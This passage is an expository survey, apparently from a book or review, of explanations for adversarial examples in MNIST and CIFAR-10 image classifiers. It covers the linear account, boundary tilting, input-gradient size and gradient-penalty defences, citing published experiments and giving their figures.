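Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression on 3s and 7s from MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% of the same images after FGSM at 0.25 per pixel. No attack within that budget can do better against this model, so 99% is its true error rate under attacks of that size, not just a lower bound. A linear classifier can therefore work well on ordinary digits and still fail on almost all perturbed ones, although one example does not show that every linear classifier must.

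On all ten digits, FGSM caused error rates of 99.9% for softmax regression and 89.4% for the maxout network. The maxout network was more confident in its mistakes, giving the wrong digit an average probability of 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for softmax regression. The attack's success shows that the gradient at the original image is still a useful guide after each pixel has changed by 0.25, but not that the network is linear over that distance, because a curved function can also keep rising in roughly the same direction.

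More direct evidence comes from a plot of the maxout network's ten logits for a single image of a "4". As the size of the FGSM step varied, the logits followed lines with only a few bends, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against the idea that errors occur in tiny pockets scattered through the input space. But the plot covers only one image and one direction, and a network that is nearly linear in one direction can still bend sharply in others.

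"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for maxout networks trained on randomly perturbed digits. Training with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel gave an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and training with noise drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25 gave 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The worked example explains the difference, since random signs almost never line up with the weights and the training data therefore rarely includes the most harmful perturbations. However, the same result would be expected whenever harmful directions are rare, whether or not the network is linear.

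Two further experiments tested rival explanations. The first tested whether adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starts, misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted one member. The linear explanation predicts this, since an average of linear functions is also linear. The second experiment used a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. It misclassified 0.88% of unaltered images and 97.5% under FGSM, so generative training alone does not prevent the failure.

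### Shared mistakes

The result for the ensemble is a case of transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one model fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all these networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Training on different samples of images produces much the same linear classifier. For example, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of the 3s and 7s.

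"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the linear explanation with adversarial examples made for a maxout network. It compares that network's wrong answers with those of softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to how close an image is to a stored centre. When both models in a pair were wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

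The 30-point gap supports the linear account, but the 54.3% agreement also needs explaining. If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, two models would agree about 11% of the time. Perhaps some digits look alike, so any classifier confuses them in similar ways. Goodfellow and colleagues instead note that the RBF network agreed with softmax regression at nearly the same rate, 53.6%, and take this as a sign that it too has a strong linear component. If so, it is a poor nonlinear model for comparison. They conclude only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

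For linear classifiers, transfer is a theorem. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, consider data that some linear classifier separates perfectly, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. Among all the separating classifiers, one keeps the largest distance to the nearest training points. Standard theory gives its weights as $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other classifier $(w, b)$ that labels the same data correctly,

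$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) > 0,$$

because every $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ is positive. Moving an image far enough against $w^*$, or along it for the other class, therefore fools every one of these classifiers. The theorem puts no limit on how far that is, so it does not show that 0.3 would be enough.

If networks resembled the shared linear classifier, perturbations made for a linear model should fool them too, but experiments on MNIST give this little support. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five softmax regressions and five convolutional networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits. With FGSM at 0.3, perturbations transferred between the regressions more than 94% of the time and between the networks at least 49%. They then tested transfer between different types of model at 0.25. A linear support vector machine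 misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for softmax regression. The network misclassified at most 38.27% of the examples made for any model.

Charles and colleagues found a sharper asymmetry when they ran a 40-step attack on 50 networks and 50 linear SVMs at budgets up to 0.40. Perturbations made for networks transferred to other networks and, less strongly, to SVMs. Those made for SVMs fooled networks only slightly more often than random noise did. The direction in which a network is vulnerable seems to partly overlap with a linear model's, but most of what makes it harmful to the network seems to be absent from the linear model's weights.

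The linear account better predicts the shape of the vulnerable region. It implies that errors fill broad regions, since any direction that agrees well enough with the gradient should cause an error. In an exactly linear model, an attacker with five times the L2 distance needed to cause an error could cause one along any of 25 mutually perpendicular directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, searched for such directions using perturbations of L2 norm 5, roughly what PGD reaches at 0.3 per pixel. They found an average of 44 per image in a fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found an average of 15.18 directions, of which only 2.24 fooled both.

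Transfer can also arise without linearity. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that if a certain kind of generative model produces the data, any two sufficiently accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations, whatever their form. Transfer is not inevitable, however. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which linear and quadratic models were both vulnerable, but perturbations did not transfer between them.

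### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the claim that linearity and many pixels are enough to explain adversarial examples. They first object that the argument accounts only for the change in the score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the number of pixels grows, the score grows too, and the ratio of the change to the score stays the same.

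One test of the linear explanation used MNIST 3s and 7s at their original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both sets. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both norms correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images had over fifty times as many pixels.

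They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the noise and weighted all the pixels on the right about equally. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to change the pixels on the right by 0.5, turning them mid-grey. A perturbation of 0.3 per pixel would therefore cause no errors, even though the model is linear and has nearly thirteen times as many inputs as an MNIST classifier. Robustness depends on the ratio $s(x)/\|w\|_1$, which is not determined by linearity or the number of pixels.

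One proposed alternative starts from the fact that digits vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. In a simplified picture, the images lie on a thin sheet, and the decision boundary cuts through it at right angles. If the boundary tilts about the line where it crosses the sheet, every image on the sheet keeps its label. But the boundary now runs close above or below the images, so a small step off the sheet can cross it. A random step is unlikely to point that way, which would explain why random noise has so little effect.

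Tilting can be nearly free in terms of accuracy. In one calculation, Tanay and Griffin take data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the thin direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. Their follow-up, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018), gives the cost in robustness. For two classes of equal size with mean images $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the average L2 distance to the boundary is

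$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

counting misclassified images as negative, where $\theta$ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two means. The distance is greatest when the weights are proportional to the difference of the means, and it shrinks towards zero as $\theta$ approaches a right angle.

Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation, which penalises large weights and so discourages the classifier from fitting every training image. With the strongest regularisation, the weights were about 4 degrees from the difference between the class means and looked like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. With weak regularisation, the angle reached about 83 degrees and the weights looked like random noise. By the formula, the average distance to the boundary at that angle is about an eighth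 of what it was with the strongest regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With less regularisation, the boundary tilted further only to fit the last few training images, and test error rose.

So the direction of the weights can greatly change a linear classifier's robustness. But the experiment measured L2 distances, so it doesn't show how many errors remain under a fixed limit per pixel.

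### Repeating the logistic regression test

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, returned to logistic regression on 3s and 7s with perturbations of 0.25 per pixel and supplied the missing figures. They added weight decay, an L1 or L2 penalty on the size of the weights. In one case they also initialized the weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. For comparison, they trained a model on FGSM examples.

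| Training | Error, unaltered | Error, FGSM at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L2 decay, started from the class means | 4% | 59% |
| L1 decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM examples | about 4% | about 29% |

Linearity therefore did not make the 99% inevitable. L1 decay unsurprisingly helped more than L2 decay, since the damage FGSM can do is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. But Galloway and colleagues warn against judging a model by one such score. They could reduce the model trained on FGSM examples to chance accuracy by setting a small number of pixels to white.

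The same figures also support the linear account. All these classifiers failed on at least 29% of the images, even with only two digits and a budget below 0.3, while the networks described earlier have certified accuracies of about 94% on all ten digits at 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed to the likely reason, which is that a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot stay flat around each training image and still separate the classes. A network with hidden layers can do both, and the thresholds in the first layer of Mądry's robust network do something close to this.

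Goodfellow and colleagues thought that a person would not recognise the perturbation as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Galloway and colleagues see it as a blurred difference between the average digits, hidden because the sign operation gives border pixels with almost no weight the same strength as the important ones. In their regularised model, the perturbed digits looked ambiguous even to people, so some of the remaining errors may reflect real changes to the digit and not just a weakness of the classifier.

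### Do the same causes apply to deep networks?

Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of tilting, caused by overfitting. Their results may indicate why ordinary weight decay might not prevent it. When they rescaled each pixel by its typical variation before training, a linear SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, but its weight vector was about 86 degrees from the difference between the class means, because the rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly ever vary. Weight decay kept the boundary away from the images only when the classifier worked on raw pixel values, and the later layers of a network don't receive raw pixel values.

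In their 2018 follow-up, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits with two levels of weight decay. Stronger decay lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the perturbations needed to fool the network became larger and easier to interpret. They did not measure accuracy under a fixed limit on the perturbation per pixel, and they report that weight decay seems to help less as models become more nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success with L1 decay on the first layer of a maxout network. A coefficient of 0.0025 left more than 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients gave no regularisation benefit.

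*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. The 2019 paper observes that perturbations against adversarially trained networks stay closer to realistic images. This fits the conjecture, but it would also fit other explanations in which the network stops using faint patterns.

More recent theory has revived the linear explanation for untrained networks. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a series of proofs that networks with random weights have adversarial examples near most inputs, mainly because these networks are approximately linear and most inputs lie close to a decision boundary. Training changes the weights and could move the boundary away from the inputs, so these proofs do not show that the linear explanation holds for a trained MNIST classifier.

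*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that the linear account does not easily explain why iterated attacks outperform one-step ones. On MNIST at 0.3, this objection applies to only a small part of the loss in accuracy. In the networks of Agrawal and colleagues, FGSM left less than two percentage points of accuracy for the iterated attack to remove.

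The linear account therefore best explains how one gradient step can do so much harm when random noise of the same size does so little. The black-and-white toy problem disproves its claim that linearity by itself makes a classifier vulnerable. The account still has to explain why training a standard MNIST network produces local weights whose L1 norm is so large compared with the logit gaps they support. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) presents both the linear and tilting accounts and treats the cause of adversarial examples as an open problem.

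## Input gradients and the number of pixels

For small changes to an image, a deep network's input gradient at that image plays the role that the weight vector plays in a linear model. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that adversarial examples arise mainly because these gradients are large. They trace the size of the gradients to the number of pixels and to how the network's weights are initialized.

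### From the gradient to the rise in loss

A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by matching the sign of every derivative, so the largest rise is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \nabla_x L \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = \epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1.$$

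This is the earlier result for a weighted sum, with derivatives in place of weights. It ignores clipping and is exact only where the loss is linear.

The L1 norm appears because the perturbation is limited in the maximum norm. For any norm, the dual norm of a vector $v$ is the largest value that $v \cdot \delta$ can reach when $\delta$ has norm 1. The largest first-order rise in loss is therefore the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a general proposition about attacks. The maximum norm and the L1 norm are each other's duals, and the L2 norm is its own.

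The table applies the rule to a gradient whose 784 derivatives all have the same size $m$. The budgets are the norms of a change of 0.3 to every pixel.

| Norm of the perturbation | Budget | Dual norm of the gradient | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.3 | $784m$ (L1) | $235.2m$ |
| L2 | 8.4 | $28m$ (L2) | $235.2m$ |
| L1 | 235.2 | $m$ (maximum) | $235.2m$ |

The three rises are the same only because the gradient is spread evenly across the pixels. If only one pixel had a non-zero derivative, all three norms of the gradient would be equal, and the attack limited to 0.3 per pixel would have the smallest effect. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm can be up to 28 times larger, and it is largest when the derivatives for all pixels have the same magnitude.

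### Distance to the boundary

A rise in loss matters only if it changes the answer. The more useful quantity is the distance at which the correct digit would lose its lead if the logits stayed linear:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_k)(x)\|_1}.$$

This is the exact distance derived earlier if the classifier is linear, but for a deep network it is an estimate from the slope at one point. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use the L2 version, which divides by the Euclidean length of the gradient.

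As with a linear classifier, multiplying every logit by a positive constant $c$ leaves this distance unchanged, because $c$ cancels from the fraction. The loss gradient does change. When only one rival matters, it equals $-(1 - p_y)\nabla_x g$, where $g$ is the logit gap, and scaling the logits alters both factors. Take an image with a gap of 2 whose gradient has an L1 norm of 10:

| $c$ | Logit gap | L1 norm of the gap's gradient | First-order distance | L1 norm of the loss gradient |
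|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

All three networks classify every image identically and are equally robust, yet the norms of their loss gradients differ by a factor of more than 500. On a misclassified image with a gap of −2, the same scaling raises the norm from 0.55 to 8.8 and then to 50. The last row of the table shows saturation, discussed in a later section.

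First-order estimates of the loss can also be misleading at a fixed scale. In the middle row, a budget of 0.3 reduces the gap from 2 to −1, so the network makes an error. The first-order formula doesn't predict this error, because it adds only 0.36 to the initial loss of 0.13, and the total of 0.49 is below $\log 2$.

Published gradient norms are hard to compare. Jakubovitz and Giryes report an average Jacobian norm of 0.14 for a standard MNIST network, where the norm is the square root of the summed squares of all ten logits' derivatives. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) report 32.9 in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. Both networks are small, convolutional and about 99% accurate, so they can't plausibly differ 200-fold in robustness. Most of the difference in norms must come from the scale of the logits or pixels, or from how each group computed the norm.

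Recent studies disagree on whether adversarial training makes input gradients smaller. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training with a small budget significantly lowered their L1 norm on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with little change in accuracy. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial training shifted the distribution of gradient norms upwards. Both results could be right, because adversarial training can move the boundary away from the images and also make the network less confident, which raises $1 - p_y$.

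### Why more pixels mean larger gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the effect of an attack to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, $d$. That would be true if the weights kept the same average size as $d$ grew. In practice, networks start from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which stops signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. A typical weight on a pixel therefore has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the L1 norm of all $d$ weights is about

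$$d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}.$$

A unit connected to every pixel of an MNIST image might have 784 weights of size 1/28 with random signs. The L1 norm of these weights is 28, so changing each pixel by 0.3 can move the unit's sum by 8.4. If each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, the image is 56 by 56 pixels and the weights shrink to 1/56.

| Image | Weights | Size of each weight | Typical sum for a digit | Typical shift, random signs | Largest shift |
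|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 | 784 | 1/28 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| 56 by 56 | 3,136 | 1/56 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 16.8 |

Quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the largest shift but does not change the other two figures. Even on the small image, the attacker can move the sum by about 25 times its typical size. Clipping would block roughly half of the changes, because random weights have no relation to where the ink is, but a shift of about 4.2 would remain.

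Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for deep ReLU networks under these assumptions:

- Each ReLU switches off half of the time, independently of the weights.
- Units form layers, and no path from a pixel to a logit passes through the same layer twice.
- Every weight has a mean of zero and a variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and the weights on connections leaving the same pixel or unit are uncorrelated.

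The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and zero otherwise. For two hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ units, the proof runs as follows:

1. Square the sum and average over the random weights. The products of two different paths average to zero, leaving only the square of each path.
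2. Each layer multiplies a path's average square by the variance of its weight, $2/n$, and by the chance that its ReLU is on, $1/2$. The result is $1/n$, so a whole path contributes $1/(d\,n_1 n_2)$, leaving aside a constant for the output layer, which has no ReLU.
3. There are $n_1 n_2$ paths from a given pixel to a given logit, so the sum is $1/d$.

The widths of the hidden layers cancel, so a typical derivative has size $1/\sqrt{d}$ however many hidden layers there are, and the L1 norm of the gradient grows as $\sqrt{d}$. The loss gradient combines the logits' gradients and grows at the same rate. The result also covers convolutional networks in which every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, a condition that nearly holds away from the edges of the image.

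These assumptions describe a network before training. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rely on experiments for trained networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also analyses random weights, so it does not extend the theory to trained networks.

Some of the initial gradient is likely to remain after training, partly because training can leave part of the first layer unchanged. In a fully connected first layer, the update to a weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel. Some pixels near the border of MNIST are black in every training image, so without weight decay their weights keep their random initial values, and an attacker can brighten those pixels by 0.3. On enlarged images, the pixels in a block are identical, so their weights receive identical updates and the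 random differences between those weights remain. These differences have no effect on unaltered images but add to the L1 norm of the input gradient.

This may also explain why Tanay and Griffin found no loss of robustness per pixel when they enlarged MNIST digits for a linear SVM. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of training images, so they contain no noise from random initialization.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

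To see whether large gradients explain vulnerability after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10. They varied the method and the strength of the protection against attacks. One method adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

$$L(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1.$$

With the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm, this is closely related to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. The name comes from the extra backward pass needed during training to differentiate the gradient.

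Another method, adversarial augmentation, averages the loss on the original image and on an attacked copy. For an FGSM perturbation $\delta$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x) + L(x + \delta)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x) + L(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1\big] = L(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_1.$$

To first order, gradient penalties and augmentation are the same. In the experiments, the two methods gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability at matching strengths. Training with PGD gave similar results, although PGD takes several steps.

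Vulnerability is the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change. Any two networks with the same average gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced that norm. FGSM, PGD and attacks limited in the L2 norm found different numbers of errors, but vulnerability rose with the gradient norm in nearly the same way for each. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradients were nearly proportional, so penalising either gave similar protection.

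This is strong evidence that gradients matter for small attacks on these networks. It does not show that the raw gradient norm measures robustness in general, because all the networks shared one design and dataset, and nobody rescaled their logits independently of their robustness.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues next enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. They also spaced out the convolutional filters so that each covered the same part of the picture. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the gradient grew roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with it. PGD training weakened the dependence on image size and at high strengths nearly removed it, but it lowered accuracy somewhat.

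Changing the network's design had a less predictable effect. The theory implies that layers which average neighbouring units shrink the gradient, because their fixed weights are smaller than random initial ones. Networks with such layers were more robust, but their gradients after training were about ten times larger than the theory predicted. The initial weights are therefore only a rough guide to how a trained network behaves.

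### Training images and test images

On the enlarged images, after about 50 passes through the training set, gradient norms fell steadily on training images and stopped depending on the number of pixels, $d$, but on test images they rose and still scaled as $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that training flattens the network around the training images, while elsewhere the gradients tend to return to their initial behaviour.

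Larger logits could produce part of the same pattern. As the scaling example showed, they shrink the loss gradient on images the network classifies correctly and confidently, but enlarge it on images it gets wrong. A CIFAR-10 network makes many more errors on test images. In these experiments, the test loss rose late in training while the test error kept falling, as would happen if the network grew more confident in a few wrong answers.

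However, scale cannot explain everything, because vulnerability, which is measured by counting changed answers, also rose. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest gave a more robust network with slightly lower accuracy.

### The size of the attacks

These results are hard to apply to MNIST mainly because of the size of the perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wanted changes that people cannot see, so they limited the attacks to 0.5% of the pixel range when comparing training methods and to 0.08% when varying the number of pixels. A perturbation of 0.3 is 60 times the larger limit and 375 times the smaller one. Even at 0.08%, the loss on the largest images rose about twice as much as expected from the gradient at the original image.

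*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) penalises the L1 norm of the Jacobian to resist PGD attacks in the maximum norm, as the dual-norm rule suggests. However, its perturbation budget is only 0.03, a tenth of the 0.3 considered here.

The relation between gradient norm and vulnerability must also flatten at large budgets, because once an attack fools a network on nearly every image, a larger gradient cannot make it much more vulnerable. Standard MNIST networks have reached that point at 0.3, so the CIFAR-10 results are more relevant to why errors first appear at small budgets than to differences between standard networks at 0.3.

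### Enlarged digits

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, tested the effect of image size on MNIST. They replaced each pixel with a block of identical ones, giving images of 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 pixels, and measured perturbations in the L2 norm. Networks with standard training became less robust as the images grew. The square-root rule predicts no such drop, because under it the L2 norm of a logit's gradient stays constant, so an error should take a perturbation of the same L2 norm at every size. One possible reason for the drop is that Shafahi and colleagues adapted only the fully connected layer to the larger images, so each convolutional filter covered a smaller part of the digit.

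They also proved that enlarging the images does not make the task itself harder. Every possible classifier on the original digits is vulnerable to perturbations of L2 norm $\epsilon$ if and only if every possible classifier on images enlarged $b$ times per side is vulnerable, with the same probability, to perturbations of L2 norm $b\epsilon$. The factor $b$ appears because the same change per pixel has $b$ times the L2 norm on the larger image.

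The same conclusion holds when the limit applies to each pixel. A classifier for enlarged images can average each block of pixels and pass the result to a classifier for the original size. If no pixel changes by more than 0.3, no average does either. With this averaging step added, the network that Melis and colleagues certified on 93.98% of test images at 0.3 would keep that certified accuracy on enlarged digits of any size. Any extra vulnerability of a standard network on those digits therefore comes from how it is trained.

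Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Each doubling of the image's side length roughly doubled the L2 norm of the perturbations they could withstand, so their robustness per pixel stayed about the same. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 by 56 MNIST (3,136 inputs) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable with either kind of training, so the number of inputs cannot be the only cause.

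Enlarging a digit by copying pixels adds no detail, whereas a real photograph of higher resolution contains more. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the enlarged digits too simple a test and instead shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. Across a range of network designs, attacks became easier as resolution rose. The images of each class also occupied a smaller share of the space of possible images as resolution rose, which contradicts an assumption behind several proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable. The paper leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible for the greater vulnerability.

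MNIST images all have 784 pixels, and robust networks exist for inputs of that size. The square-root rule can help explain why standard training starts from such large gradients, but not why it doesn't reduce them enough.

### Gradient penalties on MNIST

If large gradients cause the collapse at 0.3, penalising them during training should prevent it. Jakubovitz and Giryes compared several penalties on MNIST. Of the three in the table below, they applied the Jacobian penalty only in a second phase of training, when the network was already accurate, and the other two from the start. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that estimates the nearest decision boundary from the local gradients, steps towards it and repeats until the predicted class changes. The last column gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's norm.

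| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Average Jacobian norm | Relative size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.08% | 0.14 | 0.207 |
| FGSM examples | 99.03% | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 99.25% | – | 0.234 |
| Penalty on differences between logit gradients | 98.64% | – | 0.290 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 98.44% | 0.0315 | 0.342 |

Penalising the Jacobian reduced its norm more than fourfold, but the perturbation needed to fool the network grew by only about two-thirds. Smaller logits probably explain much of the reduction, though a slope that changes as the input moves away from the image would have a similar effect.

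An MNIST image has an L2 norm of about 9, so the distances in the first and last rows are roughly 1.9 and 3.1. Both are smaller than the 4.5 to 5 estimated earlier for PGD at 0.3 per pixel. The comparison is loose because the two attacks spread their changes differently, but it gives little reason to expect even the best of these networks to withstand PGD at 0.3.

Hoffman and colleagues used a Jacobian penalty to reduce the norm much further, from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Ordinary weight decay reduced it to 4.6. In cross-sections of the input space, the penalty moved the decision boundaries away from the images, while weight decay smoothed them without necessarily moving them away. The penalty also improved accuracy under PGD, but the attack could change each pixel by at most 32/255, or about 0.125, so accuracy at 0.3 is unknown.

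Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation at larger perturbations, using a network with the same layer sizes as Mądry and colleagues' network. The network trained with double backpropagation strongly resisted FGSM examples made for other networks. A network trained on FGSM examples at 0.3 sometimes did slightly better at perturbations up to 0.3, but the double backpropagation network generally did better at larger ones.

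However, the penalised network seemed vulnerable to FGSM examples computed from its own gradient. If the first-order account held for perturbations up to 0.3, a smaller gradient should protect against exactly this attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the strength of the penalty by testing against transferred examples, so a different strength might have worked better.

Some of the penalised network's errors also looked more reasonable to people. In a study with 11 participants, Ross and Doshi-Velez used an attack that alters a few pixels at a time until the network gives a chosen wrong digit. Participants agreed with the wrong digit for 16.4% of the images made against the penalised network and for 2.0% of those made against the standard one. The attack did not limit changes to 0.3 per pixel, so we can infer little from these figures about perturbations within that limit.

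*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) tests a method at 0.3 per pixel that changes the pattern of the input gradient instead of its size. They trained a classifier so that its gradient, after a small adjustment, would look like a real digit to a second network. The classifier got 98.1% of the images right under a 40-step PGD attack, although its training included no adversarial examples. Their standard network scored 76.5% under FGSM but 0% after only five steps of PGD, so a single gradient at the original image was a poor guide to that network's nearest error.

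The 98.1% is higher than the 94.64% that Melis and colleagues' network kept under AutoAttack. But the MNIST tests used only FGSM and PGD, which both follow the gradient that the training had changed. Gradient masking could therefore explain the score, and ruling it out would require an attack that does not use the gradient.

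## How far the network stays linear inside the 0.3 box

The first-order formulas apply the gradient at the original image to the whole box. This is reasonable if the gradient changes little between that image and the box's corners.

### Crossing linear regions

A ReLU network is exactly linear wherever the same units stay on, so its gradient can change only where a unit switches on or off. Each switch adds or removes one unit's contribution, so neighbouring regions may have almost the same gradient, but hundreds of switches can change the gradient completely.

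Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, list every region that a straight path crosses:

1. Compute each first-layer unit's sum at the start of the path, $s$, and at its end, $s'$. The sum changes at a constant rate, so the unit switches at the fraction $-s/(s' - s)$ of the way if that lies between 0 and 1.
2. Cut the path at all these points. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so its outputs also follow a straight line.
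3. Treat each piece as a new path into the next layer, and repeat to the end of the network.

In three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the path from a black image to a test image crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 regions on average.

The untrained unit described earlier, with 784 weights of size 1/28, gives a rough estimate for MNIST. Its sum typically has a size of 0.33, and a step of 0.3 per pixel with random signs typically shifts it by 0.3. If the sum and the shift are independent and normally distributed, the sum changes sign with probability $\arctan(0.3/0.33)/\pi$, or about 23%. In a layer of 512 such units, about 120 would switch during the step. Training changes these numbers, but it is unlikely to keep a standard network inside one linear region.

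### Two measures of linearity

The linearisation error is the largest difference, anywhere in the box, between the true loss and its first-order prediction:

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \big| L(x') - L(x) - \nabla_x L(x)\cdot(x' - x) \big|.$$

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) estimates the linearisation error with a 50-step search, since finding the exact maximum is hard. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) uses gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point of the box. It equals 1 if all the gradients point the same way and is near 0 if they are almost perpendicular. Unlike the linearisation error, it does not depend on their length.

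Both measures usually describe the loss, which can curve even when the logits don't. Take the earlier example of a logit gap of 2 whose gradient has an L1 norm of 10, and suppose there is only one rival digit and the gap is exactly linear. FGSM at 0.3 lowers the gap to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31, whereas the first-order prediction for the loss is 0.48. The linearisation error of the loss is therefore at least 0.83, although the gap has no error and the gradient alignment is 1. Measuring the gap is a better way to tell whether one gradient can guide an attack.

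### Comparing one step with many

If the logit gap were linear throughout the box, an attack that followed its gradient would reach the gap's lowest point in one step, and iterating would not help. This is only nearly true for FGSM with ten digits, because its step combines the gradients for several rival digits. An iterated attack might therefore do slightly better even against softmax regression, but a large advantage for iteration is still evidence of curvature.

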